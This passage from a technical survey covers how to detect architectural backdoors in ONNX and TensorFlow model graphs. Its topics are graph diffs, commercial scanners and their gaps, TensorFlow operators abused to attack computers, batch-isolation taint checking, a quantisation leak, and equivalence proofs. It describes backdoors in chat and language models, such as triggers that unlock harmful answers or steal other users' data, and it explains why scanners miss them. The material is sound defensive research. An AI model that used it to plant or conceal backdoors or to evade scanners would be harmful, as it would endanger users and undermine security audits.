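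A common optimisation in image networks shows how this works. A convolution (Conv) computes weighted sums over small patches of an image. Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) then rescales the results with fixed numbers from training, and Relu replaces negative values with zero. Since the rescaling is fixed once training has ended, an optimiser can build it into the convolution's weights and remove the separate node:

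```
before    Conv -> BatchNorm -> Relu
after     Conv -> Relu
```

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single value. Suppose the convolution multiplies its input *x* by *w* and adds *b*. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean *m*, divides by a spread *s*, multiplies by *g* and adds *h*. The optimiser can replace both steps with one convolution that has new weights:

```
two steps     z = w*x + b
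              y = g*(z - m)/s + h

merged        new w = g*w/s
              new b = g*(b - m)/s + h
```

With w = 2, b = 1, m = 3, s = 2, g = 4 and h = 5, an input of 6 gives z = 13 and then y = 25. The merged convolution has a weight of 4 and a constant of 1, so it also gives 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. Apart from possible rounding differences, the two graphs compute the same function.

Their edit distance is nevertheless 3. The shortest sequence of edits relabels BatchNorm as Relu, then deletes the old Relu and the edge leading to it. This counts only edges between nodes and leaves out the weights. Deleting BatchNorm itself would take 4 edits, because it would also mean deleting its two edges and adding a new one from the convolution to Relu. The shortest sequence therefore differs from what the optimiser did, and an auditor who read it literally would think that the optimiser had removed the Relu.

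In a longer network, where Relu's output feeds another node, deleting BatchNorm becomes the option with the fewest edits, and the distance is 4. Inserting a single multiplication between Conv and Relu in such a network also gives a distance of 4, although the merge is harmless and the added operation could change the model's behaviour. A network with fifty such merges could score up to 200 with nothing inserted, and a small backdoor would barely change the total. An auditor therefore learns much more from the list of edits than from their number.

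Calculating the exact distance also becomes impractical for large graphs, because the number of possible node pairings grows so quickly. Practical tools such as BinDiff find a good pairing but don't guarantee that it gives the smallest distance.

Some compilers split a block of code into several pieces, a similarly harmless change, so Flake's software rejoined the pieces before computing fingerprints. In the same way, an auditor could merge batch normalisation in the reference graph too. The two structures would then match, and the auditor could check whether the merged weights agree. This requires knowing which optimisations to expect.

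### What carries over to model graphs

Model graphs are easier to compare than compiled programs in some ways. An ONNX file lists its nodes and edges, whereas a binary diffing tool relies on other software to recover them from machine code. Flake's software had to ignore calls whose destination it could not determine. A model also has defined inputs and outputs that the application uses, and these give a matching method reliable places to start.

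Operator names should help too, since they label every node in a model graph with the kind of operation it performs. Marcelli and colleagues tested comparable information in programs. A neural network given only the shape of each function's control flow graph had an AUC of 0.70 and a recall@1 of 7% on the hardest task. Adding counts of the kinds of instruction in each block raised these to 0.81 and 26%.

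Flake's three numbers would be much less useful for model graphs, because they mostly describe how a function branches, and a typical model graph has few branches or none. A fingerprint for a model node would have to use other features, such as its operator, its attributes, the shapes of the arrays it handles and the nodes around it.

Repetition is a harder problem because a large language model can have dozens of layers with the same operators in the same arrangement, so few of its nodes have unique fingerprints. Matching inwards from the input and the output can still work. Suppose the reference has four identical layers in a row and the audited file has an extra multiplication after the second. Matching forwards from the input pairs the first two layers, and matching backwards from the output pairs the last two, which leaves the multiplication unmatched. But if the audited file has a fifth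 identical layer instead, the comparison can show that there is an extra layer, but not which one it is.

The layers' weights might settle that, but a purely structural comparison leaves them out. The most serious difference between programs and models is that most of a program's behaviour is in its instructions, although constants matter too, while most of a neural network's behaviour is in its weights. The same graph can recognise traffic signs or faces depending on its weights. A perfect structural match is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike. It is much better evidence that nobody has inserted any operations, which is the narrower question in a graph audit, provided that the comparison includes attributes and any constants that control the flow of data.

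### Diff tools for ONNX and the missing tests

The simplest way to compare two ONNX files is to print both as text and compare them line by line. This should work well if an attacker has edited a finished file, as in the *ShadowLogic* attack on chat models, and the auditor has the original. Most lines will be the same, and the added nodes will stand out. If the model has been exported again, the result could be almost unreadable, because every renamed value changes each line where it appears and the exporter may have written the nodes in a different order.

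A tool that compares the graphs themselves can ignore names and order. To be complete, it has to report changes to attributes, weights (including those in separate files), nested graphs, functions defined in the model and the declared operator-set version, as well as added and missing nodes at the top level. Small tools for comparing ONNX files exist, but there seem to be no published measurements of how completely they report such changes or how well they match nodes after an optimiser has rewritten the graph.

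Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of the intended architecture so that exported files can be compared with it. Software could then check for additional layers, unexpected gates that switch data on or off, and custom operators that are not in the original design. They describe this inspection as lightweight but liable to miss logic that an attacker has obscured or built into the normal computation. They give no detection rates.

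They also write that graph diffs frequently fail against backdoors spread over many layers. This claim seems too pessimistic if the auditor has an exact reference, since a complete diff would list every added node, however widely scattered. The claim is more convincing if the reference comes from a different exporter, because the auditor would then have to pick out the backdoor's nodes from a long list of harmless differences, and each node might look ordinary by itself.

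Nobody seems to have published a test of BinDiff's method, learned similarity or clone detection on backdoored model files. A useful test would need clean and altered versions of the same models, with labels showing which nodes the attacker had added. Childress and colleagues report that no mainstream benchmark yet has detailed labels for structural backdoors. The test would also need pairs of harmless files from different exporters and optimisers to measure false alarms. For now, applying these methods to model files is only a proposal based on the resemblance between programs and model graphs, and error rates measured on programs can't replace measurements on model files.

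## Scanning a file when there is no reference

Auditors often have no reference graph. The publisher may not have released a signature or source code, or a company may have thousands of files to check and no time to find an original for each. The auditor then has to judge the file without comparing it to an original, usually with a scanner, which examines a model file and labels it.

A scanner can apply rules that describe known bad patterns, compare the file's operators with a list of permitted ones, or measure how closely the file resembles known malicious samples. Malware analysts use all three methods on ordinary programs. Security companies apply rules and operator lists to model graphs, but there seem to be no published results on measuring a graph's similarity to known malicious ones.

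### Operator lists

The simplest scan checks the operator of every node against a list. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301* describes a rule that does this for TensorFlow SavedModels. The rule flags standard operators that an attacker could abuse, such as ReadFile and WriteFile, which read and write files on the user's machine. Such a list covers only dangers that someone has already identified.

A scanner can instead list the permitted operators and flag all others. The rule in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* flags any operator that is not a standard TensorFlow one, because the code behind a custom operator could do anything. This requires no knowledge of particular attacks, but it also flags models that use custom operators for good reason. Protect AI's *keras-io / TF_Decision_Trees* records a "Suspicious" label for what looks like an ordinary decision-tree model. According to Palo Alto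 Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, a user can block or allow all unknown operators but can't approve them individually, so a company that depends on one trusted custom operator has to allow all the others too.

Permitted items can also be dangerous, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) shows with Keras, a library for building neural networks. A Keras model file could name almost any Python function as a layer, and Keras would run it while loading the file. The developers responded by restricting files to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got around this by reusing functions inside Keras, so the developers tightened the check again and blocked several functions by name.

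ONNX graphs normally use a limited set of standard operators, which acts as a built-in permitted list. Digregorio and colleagues note that this makes arbitrary code execution unlikely. But an attacker can build an architectural backdoor entirely from standard operators, so a scanner also has to examine how the nodes are connected.

### Deployed rules for architectural backdoors

Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner is now part of a Palo Alto Networks product, wrote two rules for architectural backdoors, PAIT-ONNX-200 for ONNX files and PAIT-TF-200 for SavedModels. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output", and its *PAIT TF 200* repeats the definition for SavedModels.

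In outline, a graph with such a path looks like this:

```
main path        input -> Conv -> Relu -> MatMul -> Add -> output
parallel path    input -> trigger check ----------> Add
```

Harmless networks also contain parallel paths. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry a value past a few layers and add it back in later. These usually begin and end inside the network, so a rule could exclude them by considering only paths that run from the input to the output. But some networks that remove noise from images have such a path too, because they estimate the noise and subtract it from the original picture. A rule based on the definition alone would therefore flag every model of this type.

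Palo Alto Networks does not say on its public pages how the scanner finds a parallel path, whether it looks for a trigger check on that path, or whether it follows paths into nested graphs. It also does not say whether the path must be free of trainable weights, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues found necessary for a backdoor to survive retraining. The pages also give no test set, false positive rate or detection rate. An outsider therefore can't tell how much a flag, or the lack of one, should change their suspicion of a file.

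The scan results give little more detail. Palo Alto Networks' *yubidesign / nd*, a public scan result from November 2024, gives the rule's code, the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" and the verdict "Suspicious", but not the nodes or path that caused the flag. The description is more definite than the verdict. Palo Alto Networks suggests looking at the graph in Netron, a free program that draws model graphs, or contacting the model's creator. Without a location, someone using Netron would have to search the whole graph, and only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed an injected subgraph.

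JFrog, another company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, has a broader category called ONNX-BACKDOOR. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists hidden layers that activate under specific conditions, structures that bypass important computations, and conditional execution paths. Its example trigger is a red pixel at a particular position in an image. The category could cover a backdoor that changes values along the main path, which a literal search for a parallel path might miss. JFrog doesn't publish its detection method either, so it's unclear which of these structures its scanner can find.

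### Protect AI's totals and the missing trigger

Protect AI began scanning models on Hugging Face in October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company's Guardian scanner had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

These totals cover every kind of issue, including files that could run code when loaded. Protect AI gives no breakdown by rule, so suspected architectural backdoors could be a large or a tiny part of the total. The company also treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the intent, so 352,000 is not a count of attacks. In the introduction to their survey, Childress and colleagues wrongly present the totals as a count of subgraphs resembling architectural backdoors.

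Their survey also describes the flagged graphs in two incompatible ways. In discussing compilers, Childress and colleagues call Protect AI's findings the first confirmed examples of such insertions in the wild, with hidden branches that activated only on specific triggers. Elsewhere they write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches, so they treat the graphs as suspicious rather than confirmed. One of these graphs is in a publicly available file called `SoccerTwos.onnx`.

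The cautious account fits the evidence better. To confirm a backdoor, someone would need to find an input that activates the suspicious path and show that it changes the model's output in a way the design doesn't explain. No one seems to have published such a demonstration for `SoccerTwos.onnx` or any other model these rules have flagged. Researchers have demonstrated working architectural backdoors, but only in models they altered themselves.

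### Similarity to known malicious samples

Malware authors often reuse code, so analysts compare a new file with samples they have already identified. A fuzzy hash changes only slightly when the file does, so it can match near copies that a cryptographic hash would miss.

One common method cuts the file into pieces and computes a very short hash of each. To decide where to cut, the software slides a small window along the file and ends a piece wherever the bytes in the window meet a fixed condition. With one character per piece, the fuzzy hashes of two related files might look like this:

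```
known sample    T r 8 K b Q 2 m
new file        T r 8 X b Q 2 m
```

Seven of the eight pieces match, so the files are probably related. The cuts depend on the content so that an insertion changes only nearby pieces. If every piece had the same length, adding one byte near the beginning would shift the contents of all the later pieces and change their hashes.

Fuzzy hashing works poorly when recompilation has changed bytes throughout a program. Call-graph similarity is more robust because it compares which functions call which others. The software first matches functions in the two programs, much as in binary diffing, and then counts the calls they share. Suppose a known sample has 10 calls and a new program has 12, of which 8 match. Together they have 14 different calls, so one similarity score is 8/14, or 57%.

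Neither method transfers directly to model files. Most of the bytes in a typical ONNX file are weights. If a file has 28 megabytes of weights and an attacker adds 2 kilobytes of graph, the addition is less than 0.01% of the file. Comparing fuzzy hashes of two whole files would therefore mainly show whether they have the same weights.

Leaving out the weights and comparing the graphs as analysts compare call graphs solves only part of the problem. Suppose an attacker adds the same 15-edge backdoor to two unrelated models, one with 500 edges and one with 800. The first altered model shares 500 of its 515 edges with its clean original, a similarity of 97%. If the two altered models have only the backdoor in common, they share 15 of 1,315 distinct edges, or about 1%. Given the first altered model as a malware sample, a scanner that compared whole graphs would flag the clean original as a near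 copy and miss the second altered model. A scanner needs to search for the malicious part inside the larger graph, as Stephan and Cordy did for examples of bad design in Simulink models.

Scanning without a reference requires the same kind of labelled collection as a test of graph diffs, with clean and altered versions of each model and the malicious nodes marked. The collection would also need backdoors by different attackers in different kinds of model, or the scanner would recognise only the way a few researchers build them. Each sample should come in several exports, because exporters and optimisers can change the backdoor.

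There seems to be no large collection of models with structural backdoors. Childress and colleagues report that the existing examples are in small ad-hoc collections, while most public datasets contain models trained on poisoned data. They write that a 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government programme for testing backdoor detectors, included structural backdoors, but that TrojAI has not tested these extensively.

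Scans of public models have not supplied the missing samples. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models from three sharing sites and found 41 malicious ones. None of the 41 were in ONNX or SavedModel format, although about 3% of the scanned models (roughly 4,500) were ONNX files. This is only weak evidence that malicious graphs are rare, because their detector runs each model and monitors its effects on the computer, so it would miss a backdoor that only changed the model's predictions.

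### TensorFlow graphs that attack the computer

Logic inserted in a SavedModel can attack the computer running the model as well as corrupt the model's predictions. Recent research has focused on TensorFlow operators that are less obviously dangerous than ReadFile and WriteFile.

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for functions that remain in a model after someone saves it. They used a language model to classify what each function could do, and identified 1,083 with five main capabilities. They built four attacks from 20 of these functions, which leaked a file, exposed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened a command shell. Neither the scanning on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub nor the open-source scanner ModelScan detected any of the attacks.

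A 2026 version of ModelScan did somewhat better when Ali and Case ran it on the same four attacks. It flagged the file leak and the shell because their graphs contained operators for calling other machines. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four because they contained operators for saving and restoring weights. Each tool reported the same findings on harmless models with the same operators, so Ali and Case counted none of these as detections.

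That is reasonable for ModelAudit, since a SavedModel normally includes operations for saving and restoring weights. It may be too strict for ModelScan. An ordinary image classifier has little reason to call another machine, and an auditor would probably want to know that it can. A more precise rule would also check the operator's inputs. According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues proposed finding the exploitable operations in the graph and then inspecting their file paths and network addresses.

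In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) of Palo Alto Networks propose having a language model read the graph. They began with a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0, using an AI agent that could identify functions that stay in a saved model, assess whether these could be abused, look up the official documentation and search the web. The agent looked for functions that could read or write files or send or receive network data, especially where this was not their main purpose. One function it found was made for debugging but could also send data to another machine. Nabeel and Starov checked their published examples by hand, and they recommend that a person verify the agent's code, which sometimes doesn't fully work.

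Their proposed scanner would examine only models that had already passed ordinary scans. Software would extract the graph and its metadata from the SavedModel and put them into a prompt that instructs a language model to act as a security analyst. The language model would then work through three steps:

1. Check every operation for the ability to read or write files or to send or receive network data.
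2. Look for sequences of operations that would form an attack.
3. Decide whether the model is malicious, and explain the decision by describing the sequence.

The second step is the main advantage over an operator list. A model might read a file for a good reason, such as loading a vocabulary. But if a graph lists the files in a directory, reads one and sends the contents to another machine, an innocent explanation is much less likely. The written explanation would also give an auditor something to check, unlike the single word "Suspicious".

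Nabeel and Starov report no detection rate or false positive rate for this scanner. The scanner also covers only attacks on the computer. A graph that altered predictions with ordinary arithmetic would have none of the abilities in the first step, and the prompt gives the language model no reason to look further.

The nearest available test used records of behaviour, not graphs. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the records of system calls (requests to the operating system) made by 10,000 models that their detector had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unauthorised command, and the researchers added a rule for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, but they don't report how many. In one case, it misinterpreted a routine search for Python files and called the model malicious with high confidence. This suggests that a language model can find things that fixed rules miss, but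 that a person has to check its findings.

Watching a model run has so far worked better against these attacks than reading its graph. Ali and Case's detector caught all four attacks by Zhu and colleagues. The detector in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) also caught all four. It is built around a list of the actions that a model normally needs while loading, training or making predictions. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions. Both detectors can also miss an attack that doesn't activate during the test run, which is one reason to scan the file as well.

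### Labels that read like a clean result

A scanner may give a file a reassuring label even if it can't analyse the format. In their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded several malicious models to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to test the scanners there. Two were in Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, which none of the scanners supported. Both files could run arbitrary code when loaded by a vulnerable version of Skops. The results for each were:

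| Scanner | Label |
|---|---|
| Picklescan | not a pickle |
| ClamAV | No issue |
| Protect AI | No issue |
| JFrog | not a model |
| Hugging Face's final label | Safe |

Hugging Face's final label was the most severe of the individual results. This works well when at least one scanner recognises a threat, but here no scanner had analysed the format, so none raised a warning and Hugging Face labelled the file "Safe". The filename could also cause a scanner to miss a threat. Picklescan recognised a malicious pickle file when its name ended in `.pkl` or even `.onnx`, but labelled the same file "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.skops`.

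These labels matter because people rely on them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site with built-in scanners. The sample was small, and the question was about scanning in general, not particular labels.

Published accuracy figures can hide the same problem. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups of artificial model files. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, which gave it a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms), but it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 groups. It detected 22 of the malicious groups and failed to finish its analysis of the other 48, so a user who treated unfinished scans as clean would have missed 69% of the malicious groups.

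To avoid this, Lan and colleagues recorded "clean" separately from "not applicable", "incomplete" and "error". They tested only pickle and PyTorch files, so their figures don't measure how often scanners fail to finish on ONNX files, but reports on ONNX scans need the same distinction. A scanner might check every operator in an ONNX graph but have no rule for suspicious paths, or be unable to open a custom operator's implementation. If its report reads "No issue", the auditor can't tell which checks it performed.

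## Proving that a graph has a stated property

A scanner checks whether a graph resembles known attacks, which is rarely enough to determine whether the graph is harmful. An auditor can instead try to prove that the graph cannot cause one specific harm on any input. This proof requires neither a reference graph nor a collection of malicious samples.

Model graphs suit this kind of proof better than ordinary programs do. The complicated control flow of ordinary programs usually limits analysts to searching for possible leaks, as Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. A model graph has so little control flow that software can follow every route the data might take. Their tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, does this to prove that users whose requests share a batch can't affect one another's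 results.

### Following each user's data through a batch

Servers often run a model on several users' requests at once to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on its own request. Küchler and colleagues built architectural backdoors that broke this rule in language models. When the attacker's request contained a trigger, the attacker could receive another user's answer or control what that user received. Two of these backdoors together added 19 nodes to a model that had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Someone reading the graph would be very unlikely to find them, and ordinary tests would almost never contain the trigger.

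The checker uses taint analysis, which follows labels through a program or graph to see which inputs can affect which outputs. It has three steps:

1. Give every number in the input a label that identifies the user who supplied it. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
2. Go through the graph and work out the labels on each node's results from the labels on the values it reads.
3. Check the labels on the output. The graph passes if each user's part of the output carries only that user's label.

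The second step needs a rule for each operator, but the rules are usually simpler than the operators. Relu changes each number separately, so each result keeps the label of its input. Add combines pairs of numbers, so each result gets the labels of both. Each MatMul result gets the labels of all the numbers used to compute it. Reshape only rearranges numbers, so the checker rearranges the labels to match. Operators that pick out or overwrite parts of an array, such as Gather and ScatterND, need different rules.

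These rules record what could affect a value, whether or not it did on a particular run. Suppose a graph puts either user 1's or user 2's answer in user 1's place, depending on a hidden trigger. The result carries both users' labels even if the trigger never appears, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what the trigger is.

The same caution can produce false alarms. If a graph added user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracted it again, the result would no longer depend on user 2, but it would still carry both labels. A pass therefore proves isolation, but a failure shows only that a leak is possible.

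### Why the smallest and largest label are enough

In a large batch, almost any combination of users could influence a given number, and storing the full list for every number in a model would be expensive. Küchler and colleagues store only the smallest and largest label. When a node combines two values, the checker keeps the smaller of the two smallest labels and the larger of the two largest. Here is how that works with two users, whose inputs are *x1* and *x2*:

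```
value              smallest    largest
x1                    1           1
x2                    2           2
Relu(x1)              1           1
x1 * weight           1           1
x1 + x2               1           2
(x1 + x2) + x1        1           2
```

The value depends on one user if the two labels are equal, and may depend on more than one if they differ. Weights have a neutral label, whose smallest value is plus infinity and largest value is minus infinity, so combining a user's number with a weight leaves that user's label unchanged.

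Later operations can't hide a mixture, because the smallest label can never rise and the largest can never fall. Once a value has the pair (1, 2), every result computed from it under these rules will also have unequal labels. The final check compares the labels with the expected user, so it also catches a swap in which user 1's output has the pair (2, 2).

With three users, the pair (1, 3) could mean that a value depends on users 1 and 3 or on all three. The checker can't distinguish these cases, but both break isolation.

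### Results on 1,680 ONNX files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on files from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They took the 519 repositories with permissive licences and kept two lower-precision versions of each model where available, which gave them 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte. The checker proved 361 files safe and found possible leaks between users in 269. Checking even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics card.

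The other 1,050 files (62.5%) got neither result. Before running the checker, the researchers filtered the files. Each file had to pass ONNX's validity check. After the researchers fixed the sizes of its inputs, software had to be able to determine the size of every array in the graph. The researchers then had to establish that the model used batching and identify which dimension of the input and output separated the users. Finally, the checker had to have a rule for every operator in the file.

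Files excluded by different filters deserve different levels of concern. A model that doesn't use batching has no other users' data to leak. But a file with an unsupported operator could contain the kind of backdoor the checker was designed to find, so the auditor can't count it as safe.

The proportions may not hold for other collections. All the files came from one community, and one of the two versions that Küchler and colleagues selected stores numbers as 8-bit integers. Including that version probably raised the number of leaks, because the researchers traced the leakage to an operator that converts numbers to 8-bit integers.

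### The dynamic-quantisation leak

The operator is DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantisation rounds numbers to a small set of evenly spaced values. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so the gap between neighbours is the data's range divided by 255. Static quantisation fixes this range in advance, while dynamic quantisation calculates it from the data as the model runs. DynamicQuantizeLinear uses the smallest and largest numbers in the whole array, which in a batch contains every user's data.

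Suppose user 1's numbers run from 0 to 2.55. If user 2's numbers are in the same range, the gap is 0.01, and user 1's value of 1.23 stays at 1.23. If user 2's largest number is 25.5, the gap grows to 0.1, and user 1's value becomes 1.2. User 1's output can then depend slightly on what user 2 sent, even though nobody intended any harm.

*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could exploit this leak, though Küchler and colleagues had thought that might be difficult. In experiments with language models, the attacker recovered another user's tokens (words or pieces of words) with 99.6 to 100% accuracy. With image classifiers, the attacker could identify the exact image another user had submitted if that image was in a public dataset the attacker had. The batches contained only two requests, and the attacker knew which model was running. Foerster and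 colleagues expect attacks on real services to be harder, partly because differences in hardware and software make outputs less reproducible.

They found vulnerable settings in four widely used frameworks, including ONNX Runtime, whose dynamic quantisation function computes one range for the whole array by default. Computing a separate range for each token removes the leak, and many systems for serving language models already do this because it is also more accurate. The checker found this privacy problem without an example of an attack to match against.

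### Conditions on the proof

Each proof covers only the input sizes that the auditor fixed beforehand. An attacker could build a backdoor that activates only at some other size, so Küchler and colleagues say companies must check every variant they deploy. For their survey of public files, they had to choose default sizes from the names of the inputs and review special cases by hand. Engineers deploying their own model should already know the right sizes. The checker can't analyse models where an array's size depends on a user's data.

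The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully and that the server sends each answer to the right user. A chatbot usually stores intermediate results between one word and the next, so the server must also keep each user's results separate. The analysis does not cover leaks through timing. The supporting software is a smaller source of doubt, since ONNX lists "limited formal verification" of its validity checker as a known limitation.

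A graph can keep users' data separate and still contain a different backdoor. In the *ShadowLogic* attack, a trigger in a user's own request made the model answer harmful questions. The answer went back to the same user, so a graph with that backdoor could pass a check for isolation between users. An auditor can use labels to tell whose data reached an output, but not whether the model should have refused the request. Auditors can only prove the absence of a harm that has been defined in terms of the graph, and isolation between users is unusually easy to define that way.

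### Equivalence checking

An auditor who has a reference graph can try to prove the broader property that the audited graph computes the same function as the reference, which is called equivalence checking. This is particularly useful after optimisation, when a graph diff may list hundreds of harmless changes, because a proof of equivalence removes the need to review them one by one. The proof does not rule out inserted logic that is already in the reference.

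Running both graphs on test inputs is not enough, since the inputs are unlikely to include the trigger. Several recent tools use an e-graph instead, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Take two graphs that compute the same thing in different ways:

```
graph A    s = x + a              y = 2*s
graph B    p = 2*x    q = 2*a     z = p + q
rule       2*(u + v) = 2*u + 2*v
```

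The software puts both graphs into one e-graph and matches their inputs, *x* and *a*. It then applies the rule to *y*, which shows that *y* equals 2\*x + 2\*a. Graph B already contains these two products as *p* and *q*, so *y* equals *p* + *q*, which is *z*, and the software puts *y* and *z* into the same group. *HEC* (2025), which uses the method to check transformations of program code, counts two programs as equivalent when their final results are in the same group.

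If somebody inserted an operation that changed graph B's output, software with correct rules could never prove the two outputs equal. But the check can also fail because the software lacks a rule it needs, so a failed check doesn't prove that the graphs differ.

A wrong rule is more dangerous because it could make a malicious graph appear equivalent. Tools can test rules with an SMT solver, software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The tool uses the solver to search for a case in which the two sides of the rule differ. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rule is correct.

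*Axon* (2026), an optimiser for tensor programs, uses this method to check its own changes. It can prove, for example, that scaling each row of a matrix before a multiplication gives the same result as scaling the rows afterwards. It can't prove a simpler-looking case, in which the two sides multiply the same three factors in a different order and one factor is the output of a sigmoid function, which the solver treats as unknown. *Prism* (2026) describes another optimiser that uses e-graphs to check its results. Such checks could catch some optimisation errors before a file is published, but an auditor would have to trust the publisher's copy of the optimiser or repeat the check.

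### Equivalence proofs for large models

Childress and colleagues warn that scale and complexity are barriers to formal verification, especially when a compiled model differs from its source. Scale now looks like a smaller obstacle when comparing two graphs. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that compares the graph of a model written for one device with the version that runs across many. Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

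Scalify can do this because it works on the graph's operations and doesn't carry out the model's arithmetic, so larger arrays take no longer to check. It also divides the graph into layers and reuses the earlier result when a layer has the same form as a previous one. Without this division, it ran out of resources even on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

When a check fails, Scalify looks for nodes that it could not match even though their inputs matched, and it reports the corresponding lines of source code. It detected 17 of 19 bugs reproduced from real projects and exposed five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software. An auditor looking for inserted logic would want the same kind of report, because it narrows the search to where the graphs diverge. However, these bugs were accidental, and people who hide backdoors may choose changes that are harder to detect.

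*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks plans for distributing a model's training over many machines. It verified those for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). It uses an SMT solver and reasons about individual array elements, which takes days for the Llama model, according to Zulkifli and colleagues.

Two independently written implementations of a model are harder to compare, because they may use different operators throughout. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool for this case. Emerge runs both graphs on the same input and looks for intermediate values that match. It works out a general rule that would explain each match, checks the rule and adds it to the e-graph. It also compares the loaded weights, so it can recognise the same matrix when one implementation stores it with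 rows and columns swapped.

Zhan and colleagues used Emerge to compare implementations from Hugging Face's Transformers library with those from vLLM, a system for serving language models quickly. Emerge took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new issues. In one of the new issues, the software ignored a setting that scales part of GPT-2's computation, a small arithmetic change that a purely structural comparison might miss.

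| Tool | Graphs compared | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalify | One-device and distributed versions | 405 billion parameters | 2 min 37 s |
| TrainVerify | Original model and distributed training plan | 671 billion parameters | Days for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Emerge | Transformers and vLLM versions | 12 billion parameters | 350 s |

Emerge doesn't prove every equivalence it accepts. Of the 86 rule instances in the tests, an SMT solver proved 64, and Emerge accepted the other 22 after trying them on random inputs. Many of these 22 involved attention, a central operation in language models that vLLM runs as a single block Emerge can't inspect. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong results from the 22, but random inputs would be unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so an auditor should trust them much less than the 64 that were proved.

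Emerge also learns only from the parts of a model that run. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that the test inputs never reached, and an attacker could put a backdoor in such a branch. Zhan and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to ONNX Runtime. Scalify's tests used graphs from Amazon's software, so neither tool has been shown to check an ONNX file against its optimised version.

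### Rounding

Two mathematically equivalent graphs can give slightly different outputs on a computer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Optimisers routinely reorder calculations, so an auditor who demanded identical outputs would reject many harmless optimisations.

Scalify and TrainVerify avoid this problem by comparing mathematical operations instead of computed numbers. Scalify can still report that two versions use different number types, but its proof doesn't limit how far rounding could push the outputs apart. Emerge does compare numbers to find possible matches, but it must then justify each match with a rule. The default tolerance for this comparison is 0.01, absolute or relative, which would allow a difference of about 0.5 at a value of 50.

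When an optimiser merges batch normalisation into a convolution, it rounds the new weights before saving them, so the saved graph is only approximately equivalent to the original, even if the merge formulas are exact. An auditor would need to prove the formulas correct and then check the saved weights against them within a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, someone could hide a deliberate change within it.

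### What neural network verifiers can prove

Equivalence checking shows only whether two graphs give the same answers, not whether those answers are sensible. Neural network verifiers use the actual weights to check properties of a model's answers. Many try to prove local robustness, which for an image classifier means that no small change to a given image changes the answer.

These proofs cover one small neighbourhood at a time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report that existing verifiers are either too slow or too imprecise to work well on a large set of images. Their verifier saves time by grouping neighbourhoods for which the network's calculations are similar and checking them together. An auditor would still learn only about the chosen images and their neighbourhoods, not about every image a user might submit.

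A trigger can easily lie outside that area. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the verifier proves that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel alters the network's answer. A trigger that turns one black pixel white changes that pixel by 1, a hundred times the limit, so the proof doesn't rule it out. An attacker can also exploit rounding errors to fool a verifier, as shown by two 2021 studies that Foerster and colleagues cite, one by Jia and Rinard and the other by Zombori and colleagues.

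## False alarms from legitimate models and optimisations

Developers often change a model's graph for harmless reasons, and some harmless models have structures that resemble backdoors. An audit will therefore flag some files that nobody has tampered with. The number depends on the tool's false positive rate, the share of harmless files it flags. Because malicious files are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

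### Ordinary changes and the checks they set off

Constant folding is one of the simplest changes. If part of a graph uses only stored numbers, its result is the same on every run, so an optimiser can calculate it once and store the answer:

```
before    stored a = 2, b = 3      c = a*b      y = x*c
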